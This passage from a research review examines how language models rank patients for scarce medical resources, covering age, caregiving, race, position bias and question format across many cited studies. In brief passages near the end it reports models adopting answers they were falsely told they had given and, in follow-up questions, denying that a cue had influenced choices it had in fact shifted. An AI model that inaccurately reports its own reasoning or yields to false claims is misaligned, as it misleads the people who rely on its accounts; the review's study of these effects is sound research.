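Temperature also affected some models' rankings. At temperatures of 0 and 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash no longer put drinking strictly first. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked all eight patients in the same order as people at the usual setting, but not at 0, and at 2 its win-rates were all between 46% and 53%, close to random choice. The DeepSeek rankings stayed the same at every temperature, and Dickerson and colleagues describe no change in those models' priorities without memory. Of the rules in this experiment, DeepSeek's age-first rule is the most likely to be stable.

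The way the answers are combined can change which attribute seems to matter most. The researchers also used the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the ranking that conflicts least with the head-to-head results. Under this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks every young patient above every old one, although its win-rates suggest a balance between age and drinking. Gemma 3 switches from putting drinking first to putting age first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku switches the other way, to a strict drinking-first order. The table above avoids this problem because it doesn't need a ranking. In it, age and drinking have about equal weight for all three models.

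### Contested cases

We learn little from agreement on easy questions, so the third experiment includes pairs of patients that had divided people in a 2024 survey by Kyle Boerstler and colleagues, along with some that hadn't. The human data come from 150 people who answered over several sessions, and their answers to the divisive pairs often changed between sessions. Each model answered every question 30 times, with no memory of its other answers.

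There were two kinds of patient description, neither of which mentioned age. One gave the number of serious crimes committed, number of child dependents, daily drinks before diagnosis, and decades of life to be gained. The other gave years of life to be gained, number of elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant, and weight.

When one patient was better on every count, the models chose that patient, as did typically more than 90% of people. When the facts pulled in different directions, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. The models also tended to treat a criminal record as decisive, even when the patient with the record had child dependents or drank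 less, while people were willing to weigh these factors against each other.

The weight on years gained is the clearest evidence in the three experiments for something like life-year maximisation, because here the description states the benefit and a model doesn't have to infer it from age. The other results fit less well. Life-year maximisation would ignore a criminal record, and it would count working hours only under a broader measure of benefit, such as the one by Hansen and colleagues that includes productivity. The models seem to respond to several things that make a patient look like a good investment or a good person, including the years the patient is expected to gain.

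People's concern for waiting time reflects a different principle, first come, first served, which Persad and colleagues include among their eight simple principles. It gives priority to patients who have waited longer, so it depends on what has already happened to them. Someone who holds this principle can reject the model's choice without disputing any of its estimates.

The third experiment doesn't show whether the models also favour youth itself, because it states the years gained but not the patients' ages. The first two vary age but leave out the years gained. Separating fair innings from life-year maximisation requires descriptions that give both.

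Real patient records could in principle supply both facts. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used records from the American transplant registry to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all since superseded. Each model was given 20 donor kidneys, with 15 medically suitable candidates for each kidney. In one task the model chose a single candidate, and in the other it ranked all 15. The records included each candidate's age on joining the list and an official estimate of survival after a transplant.

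However, the researchers compared outcomes by gender and ethnicity, so the study doesn't show how much age counted. For example, all three models ranked women and Asian candidates higher when the records left out blood type, height and weight. In their explanations, the models often cited time on the waiting list and distance from the donor kidney, both of which are easy to rank. But the models in the third kidney experiment gave waiting time less weight than people did. The two findings may not conflict, since a model can mention waiting time without giving it much weight, and a registry record contains different facts from a five-line description.

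## Choosing between patients who would benefit equally

In the kidney experiments, the younger patient could always have had more years to gain, so a preference for youth might have been a preference for extra years of life. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, tried to rule this out by telling the model with every question that both patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit.

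The test, run on 8 October 2025, used gpt-5-chat-latest, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5. Each of the seven settings had one resource to allocate: a place with a complex-care team, home monitoring, intensive social work, a quick specialist appointment, fast-track mental health care, a grant for rehabilitation equipment, or money from a hospital's foundation. Each description gave the patient's age (30, 60 or 90), gender, race, grooming, occupation, connections to the institution's leaders, public profile and history of donations.

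These facts can be combined into 8,748 different patients. For each setting, the researchers shuffled the patients into 4,374 pairs that differed in at least two facts, for a total of 30,618 choices. The model made each choice in a new conversation, picking one patient and scoring each patient's priority from 0 to 100.

Under life-year maximisation a 30-year-old and a 90-year-old would therefore tie, and any age weighting needs another explanation.

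### The drop after 60

Being 30 instead of 60 multiplied a patient's odds of selection by 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.14), so there may have been no effect. Being 90 instead of 60 multiplied the odds by 0.23. Priority scores also rose by 1.3 points at age 30 and fell by 5.1 at age 90. The 1.3-point rise is statistically significant, so the model slightly favoured 30-year-olds over 60-year-olds, though this hardly showed in its choices.

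Odds ratios multiply, so a fair comparison of the two age steps uses logarithms. The log-odds fall by 0.06 between 30 and 60 and by 1.45 between 60 and 90, about 24 times as much. That multiple is imprecise because the first drop is close to zero. If the first drop were at the upper end of its confidence interval, the multiple would be about 11. In the priority scores, the later drop is only about 4 times the earlier one.

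This is the reverse of the square-root prioritarian pattern for patients who will die untreated, where the bigger fall comes before 60. It looks more like a fair-innings threshold somewhere between 60 and 90. In Davies's terms, the old lose priority but the young don't gain any. The kidney experiment could not show this distinction because it used only two ages.

However, none of the seven resources is a life-saving treatment, which changes what the graded principles predict. If nobody is about to die, a person's lifetime total includes the years still to come, so a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old can expect similar totals. The fair-innings weights that Williams calculated for such people follow the same pattern as the model's choices, nearly flat up to 60 and lower at 80. The audit is therefore evidence against a graded rule only if the model treated the patients as though their lives were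 at stake. A difference of less than a tenth in the weights seems too small to cut someone's odds to a quarter, but a forced choice can magnify small differences, as explained below.

A preference for productive people could also produce a late drop. *Measuring people's preferences regarding ageism in health* distinguishes this "productivity ageism" from ageism based on maximising health or on fair innings. This explanation fits poorly here, because the descriptions state each patient's occupation and the model strongly disfavoured people in high-status jobs.

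### Can a 90-year-old benefit equally?

The model may also not have treated the benefits as equal. "Identical prognosis" could mean that an illness will take the same course in both patients, which leaves the 90-year-old with fewer years to use a rehabilitation grant. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes a similar problem with human respondents, who revise their other beliefs about a case when they learn one fact about it. For example, calling a country a democracy changes where people think it is.

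Other models have used age as a clinical clue. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) tested six models that process speech. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, recommended surgery for 85.3% of young patients and 73.5% of elderly ones. Four of the six gave significantly different recommendations by age, and five did when asked to reason step by step. In two models, including Qwen2.5-3B, this reasoning reversed which age group was recommended surgery more often.

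*Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* found a clearer mistake about need when a language model compared pairs of children using their emergency notes. The model identified the sicker child nearly 90% of the time when an infant was sicker than an adolescent, but only half the time when the adolescent was sicker. Someone who saw only the model's choices might have concluded that it valued infants more.

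Doctors' decisions can be ambiguous in the same way. Svantesson, Jarl and colleagues (2025), in *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care*, studied 329 COVID-19 patients aged 65 or over in Sweden. Of the factors they examined, which included frailty and other illnesses, only being 80 or over was significantly associated with not being admitted to intensive care. Some medical notes cited age itself, and others cited a poor chance of recovery. Because the researchers compared only two age groups, 65 to 79 and 80 or over, their results can't distinguish a cutoff at 80 from a gradual decline in admissions with age.

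Testing more ages would help to separate the explanations. A model that applies a threshold at 70 would treat a 75-year-old and a 90-year-old equally, while a model that assumes older people benefit less should favour the 75-year-old. To locate a cutoff, researchers could use the age pairs from a British survey, *Which factors should be included in triage?*, which stated that both patients had the same chance of survival and life expectancy. In two of its pairs, 82 against 66 and 71 against 55, the patients are 16 years apart. A threshold at 75 separates only the first pair, so if a model favoured the younger patient in that pair but not in the second, the size of the age gap couldn't explain the difference.

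The question should also specify how long the benefit lasts. *Measuring people's preferences regarding ageism in health* recommends a fixed duration of benefit rather than one lasting the rest of the patient's life. For example, the question could state that the treatment gives each patient two years of better health and that both will live exactly five more years. For any preference for the young, Tsuchiya (2000) also asks in *QALYs and ageism* whether the younger patient would still come first if the older one gained more. Maximising QALYs requires choosing the older patient in that case. The paper reports an argument that fair innings would never favour the older patient, although Williams's graded weights allow it.

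The table gives the choice that each explanation predicts.

| Question | Threshold at 70 | Model assumes the old benefit less | Graded priority for shorter lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or 90, benefits stated to be equal | tie | 75 | 75, weakly |
| 60 or 90, both with two years of benefit and five years to live | 60 | tie | 60 |
| 30 or 60, on the same terms | tie | tie | 30 |
| 60 or 90, on the same terms, but the older patient's health improves twice as much | 60 | 90 | 90, unless the priority is steep |

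The ties in the middle column depend on the model accepting the more specific terms. Researchers can check whether it does by asking for its estimates separately. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this for emergency triage in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They asked models how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. If a model sends patients to hospital once the probability passes 10%, it treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit, because 0.9/0.1 is 9. All the models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, were good at ranking patients by need, but their recommendations implied widely different trade-offs.

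For the age question, researchers could ask a model in one conversation how much each patient would benefit, and in another who should get the resource. A lower estimate for the 90-year-old would show that the model did not treat the benefits as equal, despite being told they were. Equal estimates followed by a preference for the 60-year-old would suggest a value judgement but not prove one, because the model's estimate in one conversation may not determine its choice in another.

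### Does priority to the disadvantaged explain the other choices?

Age was far from the strongest influence on gpt-5-chat-latest. The table gives the main results from Gandhi and Balas. The last column shows the change from an even chance, in percentage points, averaged over patient order.

| Patient | Compared with | Odds ratio | Change in chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 16.5 | +30.7 |
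| Black | White | 8.1 | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | 4.8 | +12.8 |
| Non-binary | man | 3.7 | +10.0 |
| Woman | man | 2.35 | +6.8 |
| Dishevelled | casual appearance | 1.9 | +3.8 |
| Aged 30 | aged 60 | 1.06 | +0.4 |
| Unemployed | hourly or service work | 0.68 | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 | aged 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 |
| Large public following | not publicly known | 0.15 | −16.1 |
| Friend of the institution's leaders | no connection | 0.12 | −19.4 |
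| Major donor | non-donor | 0.09 | −18.0 |
| High-status job | hourly or service work | 0.06 | −19.5 |

If the effects multiply, as the fitted formula assumes, a 90-year-old Indigenous woman is favored over an otherwise identical 60-year-old white man by odds of about 9 to 1, because her race and gender far outweigh her age. The researchers did not test whether the effects combine this way.

Most of the choices in the table fit a preference for people whom society tends to treat worse. Gandhi and Balas note that prioritarians might defend some of these choices, though the model's answers did not mention the preference it was applying. The preference is also the opposite of a familiar human bias, since hospitals have often given donors and well-connected patients better access.

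Favouring the worse off doesn't explain the result for unemployment. An unemployed patient is usually worse off than one in hourly work, yet had only 0.68 times the odds of selection. The results for age are also hard to explain this way. A 90-year-old should often come first if "worse off" refers to a person's present condition, and the 30-year-old should have a clear advantage over the 60-year-old if it refers to a whole life cut short. The lifetime view works better when everyone is expected to live on, but the preference for a dishevelled patient would then need a different measure of disadvantage.

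Some of the penalties look more like a reaction against favouritism, because they apply to things that have little to do with how well a person's life has gone. Merely knowing someone at the institution cut a patient's odds to 0.45, and making small regular donations cut them to 0.71. These penalties go further than avoiding favouritism requires, since a hospital could do that by ignoring connections and donations.

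The model could also have been inferring financial need. The instructions said that *clinical* need was equal, so it could still have assumed that a hedge fund manager needs a foundation's money less than a cleaner does. The penalty for a high-status job was largest when the scarce resource was a foundation's money, with an odds ratio of 0.014. However, the penalty appeared in all seven settings, including those where the hospital was allocating something other than money, and concern about financial need ought to have helped the unemployed.

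Models also do not favour disadvantaged patients in every medical task. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's social characteristics. The models sent Black and homeless patients to urgent care more often, but recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. No single rule of giving priority to the worse off explains both results, or all the results in the table above.

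### The advantage of being listed first

Patient A, whom the question described first, won 76.6% of the choices. The share ranged from 61.2% to 87.4% across the seven settings. Gandhi and Balas corrected for this with a logistic regression of the form

log-odds that A wins = order effect + effects of A's attributes + effects of B's attributes

The order effect has a separate value for each setting and accounts for the general tendency to choose Patient A. Each attribute has two coefficients, b_A for when Patient A has it and b_B for when Patient B does. If being 90 counts against a patient, b_A is negative because being 90 lowers A's chances, and b_B is positive because A's chances rise when B is 90. The attribute's effect, averaged over the two positions, is (b_A − b_B)/2, and the odds ratio is the exponential of that number.

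Suppose the first of two otherwise equal patients is chosen 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that being 90 years old cuts a patient's odds to a quarter. A 90-year-old who comes first then has odds of 9 to 4 and is chosen 69% of the time. One who comes second faces an opponent with odds of 36 to 1 (9 × 4) and is chosen less than 3% of the time. The average is 36%, compared with 20% if order had no effect. Averaging the percentages treats both positions fairly but understates the age penalty, while the odds ratio recovers its full size.

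The published results are compressed toward 50% in the same way. Without an order effect, an odds ratio of 0.23 would mean that the model chose the 90-year-old over a 60-year-old about 19% of the time, but the figure averaged over both positions is 41%. If the age penalty is the same in both positions, these two figures imply that the model chooses Patient A, who is listed first, roughly 95% of the time when the patients are evenly matched.

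The correction is limited because, in 13 of the audit's 17 comparisons, the effect of an attribute differed significantly depending on whether Patient A or Patient B had it. The published ratio can therefore be the average of two quite different effects. The researchers also showed each pair in only one order and relied on the regression to balance out the effect of position. When they repeated one question 30 times in each setting, the model gave its usual answer 92.9% of the time, but the order never changed, so a bias toward Patient A would also have produced consistent answers.

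Large order effects are common in other tasks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on which of four models was judging. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the order decided from 8% to 84% of choices between texts, with a median of 40%. Models also differ in whether they favor the first option, so a correction worked out for one model can't be carried over to another. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how models judge attempts at persuasion, found that 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three preferred the second.

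### How a forced choice enlarges a small preference

The model had to name a patient and could not call a tie or propose a lottery. Suppose it gives every 60-year-old a priority score of 71 and every 90-year-old a score of 70, then always picks the higher score. It will choose the 60-year-old every time, so the odds ratio is infinite even though the scores differ by only one point out of 100. In the audit, the model chose the patient with the higher score 95.1% of the time. Being 90 was associated with a score about 5 points lower and a more than fourfold reduction in the odds of being chosen. Gandhi and Balas accept that the forced-choice format probably exaggerates the biases they measured.

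*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) measured how much question format affects models' answers by asking about people one at a time and then in pairs. In questions about who should receive some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B treated women and men almost identically when it answered yes or no about each person separately. When it had to choose between a woman and a man, it picked the woman about 88% of the time. Across the models tested, such gaps disappeared when the question contained enough information to determine an answer. The audit's patients are equal by design, so no clinical information determines the answer.

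The forced choice can also hide indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing pairs of values, and every model gave one of those answers in at least 48% of the comparisons.

These preferences can still do harm. When a hospital asks a model to fill its one available place, even a tiny preference can decide who gets it, and this can happen repeatedly. But because of the format, an odds ratio doesn't show how much benefit the model would give up to favor a younger patient. Measuring that requires increasing the other patient's benefit until the choice changes, and the audit kept the benefits equal throughout.

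### Relying on facts that predict nothing

The audit by Gandhi and Balas assumes that race, age and occupation should have no influence once need and benefit are equal. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, instead simulated patients for whom they knew exactly how predictive each fact was. They showed pairs of these patients to four models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.7-max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and asked which patient should have priority.

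Each patient was a short list of numbers with clinical names. Some numbers determined the patient's true risk. Others had no effect on risk but tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups, much as a neighbourhood score can differ between races. The researchers changed a patient's uninformative numbers to the values they would have had in the other group and recorded how often the choice changed. They showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any constant preference for one position.

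In the main test, the language models first saw 80 example patients with their risk scores. Switching the useless numbers then changed the chance of selection by 21 percentage points for Sonnet, 24 for DeepSeek, 25 for Qwen and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A simple statistical model fitted to the same examples gave these numbers no weight on average.

Wu and Xiao then made the same numbers more informative in steps, until the statistical model's reliance on them reached 23 points. The language models hardly changed their reliance. DeepSeek's was 24 points when it should have been zero and 21 when it should have been 23. It looks well calibrated in the second case only because the correct reliance had risen to about the level DeepSeek already showed.

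Part of the problem was that the models read the numbers as a scale. When the researchers replaced the uninformative numbers with "level 1" to "level 4", Sonnet's reliance was 8.6 points. When they used arbitrary two-letter codes for the same four categories, it was −1.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. Qwen's reliance fell from 26.8 to 10.1. The other two models' reliance also fell, though DeepSeek's drop could be due to chance.

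A model might give older patients lower priority simply because their age is a higher number, whatever the question says about benefit. That alone would not explain the choices in the Gandhi and Balas audit. Such a model should respond about as much to the difference between 30 and 60 as to the difference between 60 and 90, but gpt-5-chat-latest responded almost entirely to the second. It seems to have treated being 90 as relevant to fairness or prognosis.

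Wu and Xiao also found that the useless numbers had no effect when they gave Sonnet the scoring rule, including the weight of each field. Its choices then followed the rule almost without error. Gandhi and Balas told their model that the patients were equal in every clinical respect, but gave it no rule for choosing between equals.

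## Adding that a patient is a caregiver, a parent or older

Gandhi and Balas kept the two patients' benefits equal, so their audit couldn't show how much benefit a model would give up to favour one of them. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They made one patient a slightly better candidate for treatment, asked four models to divide priority between the two, and then added a fact about the patients' lives.

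The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 between 1 March and 1 May 2026. In each case, two patients had the same early-stage condition and would each gain about 20 QALYs if treatment succeeded. Person A had an 85% chance of success, for an expected gain of 17 QALYs (0.85 × 20). Person B had an 82.5% or 78.75% chance, for an expected gain of 16.5 or 15.75 QALYs, which is 0.5 or 1.25 less than A's.

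The model answered with two probabilities adding up to 1, such as 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, and the higher one counted as its recommendation. A second message added a contrast, for example "Person A has no dependents. Person B is a primary caregiver." The model then gave new probabilities, with its first answer still in the conversation. The researchers tried eight contrasts, including parenthood, age, sex, income and race, and ran every combination 20 times. In half of the combinations the hospital was only deciding whom to treat first, and in the other half it had one treatment slot left.

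Asking for probabilities allows a slight preference to appear as a slight shift, which a forced choice does not. The instructions told the models to focus on "relevant clinical considerations", such as success rates and expected health outcomes, so a model that followed them strictly would have ignored most of the added facts.

### Which facts moved the models

Adding that B was a primary caregiver moved all four models towards B, the weaker candidate. So did adding that B was a parent or came from a lower-income background. Sex made no meaningful difference to any of the models.

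Gibson and colleagues also counted flips, meaning runs in which B's probability rose from 0.5 or less to more than 0.5. After the caregiver message, GPT-5-mini flipped in 81% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 19%. GPT-5.2 flipped in no more than 20% of runs for any fact or setting. DeepSeek's low rate understates its average shift towards the caregiver, which was the largest of the four models. In some settings it had given B a lower starting probability than the other models, so even a big rise could leave B below 0.5.

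The direction of parenthood's effect is clearer than its size. The article lists parenthood among the three facts with the largest shifts, but soon afterwards groups it with facts that had little or no effect. It would make sense for parenthood to have a smaller effect than caregiving, since a primary caregiver is looking after someone now and a parent's children may be grown up.

When the message described patient A as a younger adult and patient B as an older adult, the models tended to shift towards choosing A. This flipped almost no decisions, but only because the models already favoured A.

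If the models used the stated figures, fair innings and prioritarianism can explain this shift, but life-year maximisation can't. As in the Gandhi and Balas audit, though, a model may have estimated a smaller gain for the older patient, since an 80-year-old is unlikely to live another twenty healthy years. The result also doesn't show an age threshold, because "older adult" could mean 65 or 95.

### How much benefit the models gave up for a caregiver

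If a model switches to a caregiver who would gain 0.5 QALYs less than the other patient, it treats caregiver status as worth more than 0.5 QALYs, or six months in full health. If it still prefers the other patient when the gap is 1.25 QALYs, it treats the status as worth less than 15 months in full health.

GPT-5-mini usually flipped its choice even at the larger gap of 1.25 QALYs. Its 81% flip rate averages equal numbers of runs at the two gaps, so even if it flipped every time at 0.5, it must have flipped in at least 62% of the runs at 1.25. In earlier trial runs, Gibson and colleagues saw little switching at a gap of 2.5 and no meaningful movement at 5. If those trials are a fair guide to GPT-5-mini, it usually valued caregiver status at between 1.25 and 2.5 QALYs.

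In at least four runs out of five, GPT-5.2 would give up less than 0.5 QALYs to favour a patient with the added trait. The researchers also briefly checked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, using the smaller gap and the lower-stakes setting. GPT-5.4-mini moved slightly towards the caregiver, and the other three didn't move. These checks covered only caregiving and income, so they don't show that the newer models ignore dependents in general.

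The flip rate is a poor way to estimate how many QALYs an added trait, such as being a caregiver, offsets for DeepSeek, because it depends so much on the starting probability. A better method would compare the shift in probability when the trait is added with the effect of widening the clinical gap. Suppose that, before the trait is added, a model gives B a probability of 0.44 when the gap is 0.5 QALYs and 0.38 when it is 1.25. An extra disadvantage of 0.75 QALYs lowers B's probability by 0.06, so a shift of 0.12 towards a caregiver would offset about 1.5 QALYs.

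At the larger gap, A's chance of success is only 6.25 percentage points higher than the caregiver's. Over many such choices, a hospital that always gave its last slot to the caregiver would lose, on average, one successful treatment in every 16.

This loss occurs only when one patient goes without treatment. If the hospital will treat both and is choosing the order, picking B first harms A only through the delay, which may do very little harm. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 moved more towards B when choosing the order than when a single slot was left. DeepSeek moved slightly less, and Kimi's shifts were about the same in both settings.

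The smaller gap, unlike the larger one, could also be due to rounding. "About 20 QALYs" could mean 19.5 for A and 20.5 for B, which would make A's expected gain 16.6 and B's 16.9. A model that treated the two patients as equal at this gap, and then chose based on caregiving, would not necessarily have given up any benefit.

### Family health, duty or a tie-breaker

The models may have been counting the health of the caregiver's family. *Prioritizing Parents* (Gorin, 2021) defends giving parents priority for this reason. Children who lose a parent are at greater risk of suicide and of psychological and behavioural problems, which sometimes last into adulthood, so saving the parent protects more than one person's health. Triage plans already favour doctors and nurses because they will save others, and Gorin finds it inconsistent to count that benefit but not the benefit to a child.

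Under such a rule, the family benefits only if the treatment works. Suppose B's dependents would together lose *L* QALYs without B, and B's treatment has probability *q* of working. Treating B then yields *q* × (20 + *L*) expected QALYs, compared with 17 for treating A. The two options are equal when *L* is the clinical gap divided by *q*.

| Clinical gap in QALYs | B's chance of success | Family loss above which B comes first |
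|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 0.6 QALYs |
| 1.25 | 78.75% | 1.6 QALYs |
| 2.5 | 72.5% | 3.4 QALYs |
| 5 | 60% | 8.3 QALYs |

GPT-5-mini's pattern would fit a loss to the patient's family of between 1.6 and 3.4 QALYs. That is believable, since two children who each lost one healthy year would lose 2 QALYs in total. But a lower-income background also made GPT-5-mini change its choice in 64% of runs, and that background doesn't imply that anyone depends on the patient. To explain both results, the model would need a second principle, such as priority to the disadvantaged.

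Gorin considers and rejects a different argument, that parents have a duty to look after their children and hospitals therefore have a duty to keep parents alive to do so. Society can help parents with tax breaks without taking a life-saving treatment away from someone else, and a person's decision to have a child can't by itself oblige a hospital to save that person. Lawyers and financial advisers also have duties to their clients, and nobody thinks this should give them priority for treatment.

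The preference for caregivers had disappeared by the time the clinical gap reached 5 QALYs, whereas the gap should hardly matter to a model that followed a strict duty to caregivers. A model may still follow a weaker duty, which a large enough benefit to another patient can outweigh. At least in these cases, that duty would produce the same choices as counting the family's health.

The remaining possibility is a tie-breaker, the least that Gorin asks for, and some officials have proposed one. The Governors Expert Emergency Epidemic Response Committee's *Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines for Hospitals for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a Colorado draft, first ranks patients by a score for likely survival. Among patients with equal scores, children, health workers and first responders come first. If a tie remains, the hospital may favour the sole caregiver of a child or of an elderly relative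 who can't live independently. At that stage it may also consider pregnancy and the number of life-years at stake. A random draw settles any remaining tie.

The Colorado score runs only from 1 to 8, so patients with slightly different prospects often tie. A tie-breaker would therefore favour the caregiver when patients have similar prospects and ignore caregiving when they don't, much as GPT-5-mini did. But the models didn't use Colorado's list of tie-breakers. They shifted towards patients from minority and lower-income backgrounds, although Colorado's draft excludes race and ability to pay from triage decisions.

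A model that counts the family's health should still raise B's probability a little at a gap of 5, but the rise might be too small to notice, so the lack of movement there doesn't rule out this explanation. Suppose that being a caregiver multiplies B's odds by 1.5. B's probability would rise from 0.45 to 0.55, but only from 0.05 to 0.07. Varying what the dependents stand to lose would separate this explanation from the tie-breaker. Doubling their losses should roughly double the gap at which the model switches back to A if it counts those losses, but leave that gap unchanged if caregiving is only a tie-breaker.

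### The same facts in a single message

All these explanations assume that a model gives caregiving a stable weight. Gibson and colleagues tested this by putting the clinical facts and the added fact in one message, in a new conversation, and comparing the answers with those from separate conversations without the added fact. These runs used only the smaller gap and the lower-stakes setting.

GPT-5-mini's preference for caregivers almost vanished when the caregiver detail came with all the other information instead of in a second message. The detail raised the share of runs in which the model recommended B by 81 percentage points when it came in a second message, and by 2.5 points when it came with everything else. The increase fell from 64 points to 2.5 for income, and from 45 to 5 for race.

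GPT-5-mini gave up more than 1.25 QALYs for a caregiver in most of the two-message runs, but hardly ever gave up even 0.5 when it had all the facts at once. The patients were the same in both versions, so no rule about who should benefit can explain both sets of answers. The larger sacrifice is an artifact of the two-message format.

Across the four models and eight facts, 16 of the 32 average shifts differed significantly between the two versions, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

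| Model | Shifts that differed, out of 8 | Larger with the earlier answer in view | Larger without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Unlike the other models, DeepSeek shifted less with two messages than with one, as though giving a first answer made it less likely to change. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers made the comparison. GPT-5-mini's two-message flip rates match its averages over both gaps and both settings, while the one-message runs used only the conditions in which the researchers expected the most movement. This makes GPT-5-mini's drop in the one-message runs more striking. But if the average shifts in the table mix conditions in the same way, they could make DeepSeek's two-message shifts look too small.

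### Why a late fact might count for more

Gibson and colleagues suggest that the models read too much into the second message. When somebody repeats a question and adds one fact, the choice to add it suggests that the fact matters. They compare this to the Monty Hall problem, in which the player learns something from which door the game-show host opens, as well as from what is behind it.

Hospital software could easily create the same situation by resending a record to a model whenever somebody fills in a missing detail. A patient whose record included "primary caregiver" from the start might then get lower priority than an identical patient whose record had those words added a day later.

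However, three controls produced no significant shift in any model. In one, the second message gave the patients odd and even case numbers. In another, it stated that there was no further clinical information, and the third repeated the original case. If the explanation is right, a model must first treat the new fact as potentially relevant, and the timing then adds to its weight.

The researchers also made A the caregiver instead of B, while keeping A the stronger candidate. The models then tended to move towards A. If the first result had come from a habit of moving towards the second patient, they should still have moved towards B. Across all eight facts, GPT-5-mini moved towards A in all 32 combinations of fact, gap and setting. Kimi K2.5 reversed direction in 23 of 32, DeepSeek in 18 and GPT-5.2 in 13.

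This is good evidence that the content of the caregiver message matters, because the caregiver contrast reversed most clearly in every model. The evidence is weaker for the other facts. In four of GPT-5-mini's 32 combinations, A was the older patient and the model moved towards A, against the general pattern. It may have been moving back to the stronger candidate for some other reason. But in several combinations with DeepSeek and Kimi, calling A the older adult raised B's probability, as a real preference for younger patients would.

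Earlier research suggests that the two-message format should make models less likely to change their answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, gave it advice attributed to another model, and asked again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced that answer.

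Models can also be swayed on moral questions. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 dilemmas, including whether to give a hospital bed to a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three. They then falsely told each model that it had previously given a different answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 90% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 12% of the time.

DeepSeek V4 Flash fits this pattern of sticking to an earlier answer, but the other three models in the caregiver experiment mostly do not. For them, something about the second message must have outweighed any tendency to stay consistent. Over-inference would explain this, but the experiment changed two things at once, because the model both saw its earlier answer and received the new fact in a separate message. Keeping both messages and replacing the first answer with "xx", as Kumaran and colleagues did,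 would separate the two effects.

Researchers could also make up the model's earlier answer. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps a patient's current evidence the same and changes only the risk estimate the model supposedly gave earlier, from 10% to 90%. In the caregiver case, researchers could compare made-up first answers of 0.49 and 0.30 for B to see whether the new fact matters only when the patients seem nearly tied.

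### Morally loaded wording

Gibson and colleagues think the effect of wording further supports their explanation. For income, race and caregiving, they wrote a second version of the message in more moral language, changing "lower-income background" to "disadvantaged background", for example, and "minority background" to "marginalized minority background". With the moral wording, flips in GPT-5-mini rose from 68% to 94% for income and from 61% to 92% for race. All four models shifted significantly further towards B with the loaded description of race than with the neutral one.

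The loaded phrases hint at what the user wants, but they also add information about the person. "Disadvantaged" implies more strongly than "lower-income" that a person has had a worse life, and a prioritarian has reason to respond to that difference. The result alone therefore can't show that the models were reacting to tone.

The caregiver message is a better test of whether concern for the family affected the models' choices. Its second version described B as a caregiver "with significant family responsibilities", and the average shift was about the same as with the first version. Someone weighing the dependents' losses might have given this patient more priority. But "primary caregiver" already suggests heavy responsibilities, so the extra words may have added little. Neither version states whether B cares for a child or an elderly parent. Gorin's argument depends on that difference, because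 the evidence of harm is much stronger for bereaved children than for adults who lose a carer.

Models don't always go along with what a user seems to want. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two groups to save from death, and added cues such as "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups. The cues changed the choice rates by 15 percentage points on average, but nearly 18% of the significant changes went against the cue. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 normally saved six old people over five young ones, but when cues favoured the old, it chose the young in six of eight runs.

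Both studies tested GPT-5.2. When Blandfort and colleagues ran it without step-by-step reasoning, three quarters of its significant changes in this task went against the cue, so a pointed description of a caregiver may not always help the caregiver. Asking the model would not settle this, because in follow-up questions about cases where a cue had backfired, models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice 78% of the time.

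## Letting the model draw lots or share equally

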